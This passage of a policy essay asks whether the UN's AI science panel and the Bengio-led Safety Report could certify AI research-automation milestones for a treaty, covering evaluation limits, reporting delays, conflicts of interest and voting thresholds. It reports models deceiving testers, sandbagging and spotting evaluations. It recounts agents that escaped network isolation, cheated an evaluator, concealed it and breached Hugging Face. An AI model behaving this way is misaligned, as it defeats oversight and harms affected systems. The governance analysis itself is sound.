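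### What the panels know about the problem

Both panels have written about these difficulties. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists six challenges in measuring AI:

- Companies know much more about their systems than anyone else, and they largely design the safety tests that they then have to pass.
- Models can memorise the published answers to tests.
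- Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.
- Models can deceive people about what they know, plan or can do.
- Models may notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
- Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and methods for judging how independently they can act are underdeveloped.

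For the example clause, the companies' advantage in knowledge would matter most. Memorised answers and easy tests would hardly affect a certifier's count of who ran the experiments in a laboratory's records, because nobody would be giving the AI a test. The Panel says that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. It contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, where independent outsiders assess safety.

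Evaluation awareness would matter a great deal for a trigger based on a test. The Panel notes that a model might score low on purpose, either by its own choice or because someone told it to. Nobody gains much now by giving that instruction, but a company facing limits on training would.

The Panel also describes some remedies. Testers could replace fixed question sets with live environments in which a system has to complete a task, but these cost more to build and few organisations have invested enough in them. Researchers could examine a model's internal activity, for example by training a classifier on it to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Someone could also track how systems behave with real users after release. This resembles counting who does the research, but it starts too late for this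 milestone, because a laboratory can use its best model for research months before releasing it.

The Panel writes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, and that developers set these thresholds themselves "without standardized evaluation or external verification". It calls the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability "embryonic". Its overview of the evidence gives less attention to AI research automation. The Panel mentions that AI is already useful in developing AI, and that developers increasingly need access to the most advanced models to build the next ones, but it gives no number for either that a certifier could compare with a threshold.

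The 2026 Safety Report, led by Bengio, reaches similar conclusions. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. It also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report says that progress before 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply, for example if AI speeds up AI research.

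The second Key Update, published in November 2025, counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, most of which tie extra precautions to stated levels of ability. It also reported that several companies had released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is a much lower bar than "has reached". A treaty that copied it would take effect earlier and require less of the certifier, but its parties would have to accept more false alarms.

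### How much changes while a panel writes

If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between one annual report and the next. At the slower end of the Panel's range, a doubling every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold. At METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, they grow 17-fold.

An annual report would usually include a milestone within a year of AI reaching it, but the evidence is already old when the report appears. The chart of test scores in the *Preliminary Report*, which the Panel published on 1 July, ends in the spring. If the Panel stopped adding evidence two months before publishing each report, a milestone reached just before the cutoff would appear two months later and one reached just after it would appear fourteen months later, with an average delay of eight months. The September brief on the Hugging Face breach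 took about ten weeks.

| Route | Wait after the milestone | Growth in horizons, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief at the September pace | 10 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Annual report, average wait | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Annual report, longest wait | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |

These waits are much shorter than the ten years that a full 20-year average adds to any finding on 1.5 °C, but the planet warms by only about a quarter of a degree in a decade.

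Horizons also don't translate directly into the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring that share, and it rose even faster. A straight line through its two published points rises by about four percentage points a month and reaches 50% in February 2027. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds *s*/(1 − *s*) grow at a steady rate. The odds were at most 0.01 in February 2026 and 0.35 in August, a 35-fold rise. At that rate, the share would have passed 50% in October 2026.

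Two points rated by one company's models are weak evidence, and the remaining work, such as choosing which questions to study, may be much harder to hand over. But on either line Anthropic would reach "most" before the Panel's next annual report in May 2027. It may already have done so, though only Anthropic can check.

The parties could allow for the delay by setting a lower trigger. If they want duties to start before horizons exceed *H*, certification takes *d* months and horizons double every *T* months, they should set the trigger at *H*/2^(*d*/*T*). For a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month's work, and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would be about 107 hours with the September brief's ten-week delay and 40 hours with the annual report's average delay.

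The same correction works badly for the share of research. To start duties at 50% on the S-shaped curve, the parties would need to set the trigger at about 20% if the delay were ten weeks, and at just under 1% if it were eight months. At that lower level, a certifier could hardly tell AI research automation from the work of a few enthusiastic teams.

### The brief on the July breach

The closest either panel has come to this kind of finding is the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Published on 21 September 2026, it covers the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating. Between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated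 an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

The Panel concluded that the incident was an example of a known kind of failure, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel thinks this is worse than ordinary error because better planning and problem-solving usually reduce mistakes but make a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. The Panel also found that several layers of protection failed at once, including network isolation, monitoring and response.

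These are fairly direct findings about a named company. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), and the members published these while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. So the Panel can make findings of fact on a matter that embarrasses a leading American laboratory, which was not obvious from its mandate.

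The Panel was more careful about whether the incident amounted to loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, hold it back or shut it down. A government could argue that the breach met this definition, since the agents acted for days without OpenAI noticing. Another could answer that people stopped the agents after discovering the breach. The Panel called the incident a warning about one possible route to loss of control, which implies that it didn't count the incident as loss of control. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. If a treaty had said that duties begin at "loss of control", both governments could have cited the brief to support their positions.

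The Panel also published it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates. That is sensible for an assessment of recent events. A certificate that triggers limits on training would need to be final, or at least come with a rule for what happens to the limits if the Panel revises its finding.

Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's alarms alerted it to the breach on 19 July, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that covers AI risk. OpenAI's role was public by 21 July, the date of the entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, and the Panel's brief came 26 days later.

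Ten weeks passed between the lockout and the brief. OpenAI took about one of them to notice, and outsiders and the company took more than five to establish what had happened. The brief came less than four weeks after METR's report, though the Panel may have started drafting earlier. A panel that received ready evidence could probably report within a month.

The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. METR's investigators were two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied the agents' actions, reasoning and messages to each other, most of which only OpenAI could have supplied. OpenAI's own account also describes events no outsider could have observed, such as training runs it began in May and June for research models it never meant to release.

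Without OpenAI's cooperation, the Panel could still have written a much more limited brief based on Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the Panel could have described an unexplained automated break-in. But the Panel's main conclusion is about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's logs could show what the attackers accessed, but not that the agents had set out to cheat on a test or that nobody had told them to attack.

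OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be open. The victim had already gone public, and the breach drew in the FBI, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), another entry in the database. Denial would probably have failed. When a laboratory's agents gradually take over most of its research, there is no victim, and no outside company will see the evidence on its own servers. If confirming the milestone led to limits on training, the laboratory's lawyers would have good reason to advise silence. The September brief therefore shows what the Panel can do with a cooperative company, but it probably overstates what the Panel could do with a reluctant one.

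The breach was also easier to investigate because it happened on particular dates, and investigators had to reconstruct only one chain of events. A share of research rises gradually over months, and certifiers would have to compare many teams and projects, using records that a laboratory may not have kept in a usable form.

### Arrangements that would change the result

Access to records would help most. An agreement could require each laboratory above a certain size to log who or what designed, launched and interpreted every experiment, and to send the log monthly to its national AI security institute. The institute would audit samples of the log, as a separate certifier would. The institutes would send the Panel their tallies and methods, so the Panel would never need to hold trade secrets. An outsider could then test Anthropic's index.

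The institutes would need the right to publish without a company's approval. METR disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed its post, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. But a foreign government told that a model hadn't crossed the threshold would want to know that the developer couldn't have blocked the opposite finding.

The parties would also have to write the scoring rules in advance, including the success rate, how to score cheating and which kinds of research work count. The Sol result shows they need a rule for failed measurements too. They could borrow the IAEA's approach to failed verification and treat the milestone as reached whenever a laboratory's model makes the test unreliable. Under that rule, Sol's cheating would have triggered the duties. Companies would then have a strong reason to train cheating out, whereas METR's standard rule gives them a weak reason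 to leave it in. The drawback is that a badly designed test could trigger limits on a harmless model.

The Panel would need to work differently. Its terms allow working groups, so a handful of members with full-time staff could consider the question every month without waiting for all 40 to write a report. If they had to publish a probability on a fixed date, they couldn't decline to answer and would be much less tempted to wait for better evidence. The Safety Report's team could do the same if the UK's AI Security Institute let it use confidential results.

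With monthly logs and a month to check and publish them, the average wait after a crossing would fall to about six weeks. If horizons double every four months, they would grow to about 1.3 times their length in that period. On the S-shaped curve from Anthropic's figures, a trigger set at about 29% would start the duties when the share reached 50%, and a random sample of a few hundred experiments can measure a share of 29% reasonably well. The national institutes would then do most of the certification work, and the Panel would mainly check that they had all applied the same rules.

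## Whether the panels' findings would be accepted as neutral

Good records and agreed scoring rules would make a certificate accurate, but a government that stood to lose from it would still look for reasons to call it biased. The government would start with who employs the certifiers, who pays for their work, what they have said in public and how they settle disagreements.

### What governments want from expert bodies

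*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues, concludes that people act on scientific advice about the environment and development when they find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and reasoning, and relevant advice bears on a choice its readers face. Advice is legitimate when people with conflicting interests believe that the experts treated them all fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. Adding industry scientists to a panel may improve its evidence but convince campaigners that companies control the panel.

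Governments asked for all three when the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members in February. Britain said the Panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence, rigour and range of perspectives, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Iran wanted the Panel to hear from developing countries, and China asked for attention to capacity-building, a request mostly about relevance.

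In a June article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke describes a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, while scientists need the freedom to publish findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, but governments don't use the findings of a panel that is completely cut off from them. Oweke thinks the UN's climate and biodiversity panels manage this by letting governments help set the questions and comment on drafts, while the experts keep responsibility for the conclusions. The UN Panel on AI has far more freedom than those panels and a much weaker tie to governments.

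A loose tie between the panels and governments suits a general report, because a government that ignores the report loses little. A certificate would require governments to accept a burden on the word of experts, so it needs a stronger tie, but that tie would also let governments put pressure on the experts. An agreement could address this by limiting governments' influence to the start. The parties would choose the milestone, the scoring rules and the method of appointing experts, and would then have no say over whether the milestone had been reached.

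### The members' employers

Oweke counts four members of the UN Panel whose primary posts are at big US technology companies. Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a Stanford professor.

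A tenth of the members have an employer with a commercial interest in AI. Nothing suggests that any of them has biased a finding, and their employers don't all have the same interests. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. A harsh account of OpenAI's breach might have hurt one member's employer and helped those of two others. But most of these companies would have reason to oppose limits on every laboratory.

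Four votes could decide whether a milestone is certified. If the 40 members voted 22–18 to certify, excluding the four could produce anything from an 18–18 tie to a 22–14 majority. If a finding required 37 votes, the four could block it by themselves.

Industry members should at least bring inside knowledge, but none of the four on the UN's list works at OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose figures matter most for AI research automation. Only one of their biographies, Nickel's, mentions frontier AI.

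The limit of two members per nationality also does less to ensure neutrality than it seems to, because it doesn't account for members' employers or government ties. At least ten members work for American universities or companies, including Hoda Heidari, an Iranian who teaches at Carnegie Mellon. A suspicious Chinese official might count her among the Americans. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. Members serve in a personal capacity, but AEI notes that they are unpaid, so nearly all depend on another employer.

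Members of the UN Panel must disclose their interests, but readers can't see the disclosures. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares this with practice at other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee that can make members step aside.

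The EU has a stricter rule for its own AI scientific panel, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems (European Commission, 2025). The same rule would exclude the four members Oweke counts and probably Neznamov. It might also exclude Román Orús, who co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Leslie Teo, who leads work on a language model for South-East Asia at AI Singapore.

Recusal seems a better fit for the UN Panel than exclusion. Industry members could still contribute to annual reports, but would take no part in a finding about their employer, a rival or a company in which their employer had invested. If one laboratory crossing the threshold would bring limits on all laboratories, everyone who worked for an AI company would have to step aside. The Panel would lose perhaps half a dozen of its 40 votes, leaving enough members to make a finding.

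### One person chairing both panels

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, which makes agreement between the two less informative. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* also lists the 2026 Safety Report twice among its references and relies on it for claims about progress in AI capabilities and the weakness of current governance.

Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has crossed the threshold, and that each panel is three times as likely to report a crossing when it has happened as when it hasn't. One report would raise the government's estimate to 56%, and two independent reports would raise it to 79%. If the second panel mostly repeated the first panel's reasoning, the estimate should stay close to 56%. In that case, a treaty that required both panels to agree would give less protection against error than its drafters might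 expect.

Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report's text but is one of 40 members on the UN Panel. He still has more influence there than an ordinary member because, as Oweke explains, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must work out the rules of procedure, which would govern any vote on a milestone.

Both co-chairs have also taken sides on policy. Maria Ressa announced a call for red lines, which Bengio signed, and in October he joined the scientists asking for an international regulator. Companies facing limits would cite these positions as a sign of bias. But the positions don't show that the co-chairs misread evidence, since their concern may come from what they have read.

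Tucker and colleagues make a more careful criticism. They say the *Preliminary Report* gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity but want the Panel to explain how it ranks topics. The Panel's first brief, in September, partly fits this pattern. It was about AI agents, and in February Bengio had named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). But any panel would probably have written about the Hugging Face breach.

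A treaty could require the chair of a certifying body to give up campaigning, as judges do. The Panel might then lose Bengio, whose reputation is one reason governments listen to it. A less drastic rule would let the co-chairs run the meetings but not vote on a certificate.

### Donors and staff

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder and his wife set up, supported the Panel's first report. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel gave no amounts, did not separate money from in-kind help and mentioned no conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about concentrated power.

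If the Panel certified milestones, its donors would attract more attention. Germany joined the September call for control of frontier AI, and Japan signed the Paris declaration, so an American official could present the Panel as the project of governments that already wanted limits, even though the United States could have contributed too. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular report. This wouldn't hide who the donors were, but it would make it harder for any one of them to influence a finding.

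Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work. But staff in Gill's office also raise the Panel's money, and nine rapporteurs from five parts of the UN system helped with the July report. The Panel doesn't say whether the rapporteurs answer to it on matters of substance, as its drafting staff do.

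When the report came out, Gill said in a United Nations release that the realities it recorded were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside." The Panel made no claim that strong for the report, which reviews existing research and which no member has to endorse in full. Gill's statement doesn't show that he changed the report, but his office has its own policy goals, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between his office and the science. The Safety Report has a simpler problem. One government commissions it and employs most of its secretariat.

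### What a broad consensus leaves out

Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the *Preliminary Report* was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The National also reported that the Panel deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

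Ressa described the result as the minimum that all the members agreed on. The Panel's own disclaimer requires only broad agreement and lets members reject individual points. Neither description specifies how many members can oppose a finding before the Panel drops it.

This caution would make the Panel more credible if it ever certified a milestone. A government would struggle to dismiss the finding as alarmism if members from China, Russia, the United States and Google had all accepted it. But the same caution would make the absence of a finding hard to interpret. If a finding needed 37 votes, the Panel might not issue one because no member believed that AI had reached the milestone, or because only 36 did.

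The UN describes the Panel as an early-warning system, which fits poorly with a rule that delays the most contested warnings until nearly everyone agrees. That delay worsens the "evidence dilemma" the Panel describes, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

On 21 September, the day the Panel published its brief on the breach, several members warned against apocalyptic language. Barral said "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ressa asked for a more nuanced discussion. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree.

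Industry influence through Barral's employer can't fully explain her remarks, because both co-chairs made similar ones and they support strict limits. The remarks also didn't contradict the brief. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", but it didn't predict severe loss of control. Still, opponents of limits can quote the warnings against fear, while supporters can quote the word "unravelling".

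Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting members publish notes of dissent and letting a two-thirds majority decide when they failed to reach consensus. That majority would be 27 of the 40 members, so the 22–18 split would not be enough to certify a milestone. Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish competing views and the basis for each.

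Published dissents would show readers how close the vote on a finding was. Naming the dissenters would also show whether they came from one country or industry, but it would expose them to pressure from governments and employers. The Panel could publish the count and the reasons without names, but readers would then have to trust its word that members with conflicts of interest had recused themselves. Publishing names is probably worth the risk when a vote could stop training runs, though a member from an authoritarian state might reasonably disagree.

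The Oxford proposal also included a council of governments that could review the annual report and add footnotes. This would give the panel the tie to governments that Oweke thinks a panel needs. A government could record its objection to a finding but, unlike in the IPCC's line-by-line approval, could not remove it.

### Precaution and prescription

Bengio and Ressa kept closely to the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate in July. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why they hadn't recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio said that recommendations weren't the Panel's role, and later that making them would politicise its work. When another reporter asked what would happen if governments took no notice, Ressa said that journalists would have to take the facts to the public, but that she was not speaking as co-chair.

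The September brief came closer to giving advice, using a mild form of the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Panel wrote that uncertainty about severe loss of control is not evidence that people will keep control. It can make that point about evidence without recommending anything.

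Other parts of the release are harder to defend as neutral. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is advice, although it names no particular policy. The brief also raised the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, a term that UN diplomats associate with the Security Council. The UN's news service presented the assessment as a demand, under the headline "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance".

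The Panel probably stayed within its mandate, since it proposed no law, limit or institution and the General Assembly never defined "non-prescriptive". But a government that wanted to reject a certificate could use statements like Lu's to argue that the Panel had already decided what should happen.

### How sure the experts would have to be

Precaution matters most in deciding how much doubt to accept when certifying. In the earlier example, where missing a milestone is nine times as bad as a false alarm, certifying is worthwhile once the probability that the milestone has been reached exceeds 10%. A body that reports only what nearly all its members accept would often stay silent even when the probability was well above 10%.

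In a hypothetical panel, forty members study the same evidence and reach different estimates of the chance that AI has reached a milestone.

| Members | Each member's estimate | Vote if 10% is enough | Vote if 50% is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 5% | No | No |
| All 40 | 34.5% on average | 28 yes, 12 no | 12 yes, 28 no |

The vote would pass even a two-thirds rule with a 10% standard but fail badly with a 50% standard. A body that waited for near-unanimity would publish nothing under either standard. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed milestone does 9, certifying has an expected harm of 0.655 × 1, or about 0.66. Staying silent has an expected harm of 0.345 × 9, or about 3.1, which is nearly five times as much.

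If a panel certified whenever the probability was just above 10%, almost nine in ten of those certificates would be wrong, and governments would soon ignore them. The harm from a false alarm should therefore include the damage to the panel's reputation. If that damage adds 2 units, the standard rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

The choice of ratio is political, and expertise in AI wouldn't help governments settle it, because the two errors hurt different people. A false alarm hurts the laboratories, their investors and the countries that host them, while a missed milestone could harm everyone, including people in countries with no advanced AI industry. A host government might treat the errors as equally bad and insist on 50%, but a government with no laboratories might think a missed milestone 19 times as bad and accept 5%.

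The parties should therefore set the ratio when they sign, before they know which laboratory will cross the threshold first. Scientists and economists could help by estimating what a pause would cost, but governments would have to decide how to weigh one country's losses against another's.

Governments might find it easier to agree on several probability levels than on one. An agreement could require consultation once the panel's estimate of the probability that the capability threshold had been crossed passed 10%, open records once it passed a third, and limits on training once it passed 60%. A false alarm does less harm when the duty it triggers is mild, so milder duties can apply at lower probabilities. The panel would then publish a probability, which is close to the calibrated language about uncertainty that Tucker and colleagues recommend.

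The parties would also have to say how to combine the members' estimates. In the example, the laboratory would have to open its records if the parties used the average, 34.5%, but not if they used the median, 30%. The median is harder to manipulate. If one of the doubters reported 100% instead of 5% to trigger limits, the average would rise by 2.4 points and the median would stay the same.

### A separate panel for findings with consequences

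The EU has already given an expert panel a role close to certification. The European Commission asked for applicants to a scientific panel whose tasks would include advising on which general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". Under the EU's AI Act, this panel can also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, which depend largely on capabilities. The Commission, rather than the panel, then decides whether to classify the model, and classification brings duties such as testing and incident reporting.

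The EU panel also has more of the decision-making procedures that the UN Panel lacks. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), its members adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with the secretariat, and those rules must cover voting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued in its comments on the draft, *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*, that a simple majority should also be enough to issue an alert and that European experts should hold that majority.

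That is reasonable for a European law, but the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to consider the result neutral. An international version would need members and voting rules that both could accept. It would also recruit from the same small group of specialists, because expertise on advanced AI risks is scarce worldwide, according to the institute. If a treaty barred the UN Panel's members from serving, the new panel would be more independent but would lose some of the people best able to judge the evidence. Letting them serve on both panels would repeat the shared-chair problem with more people.
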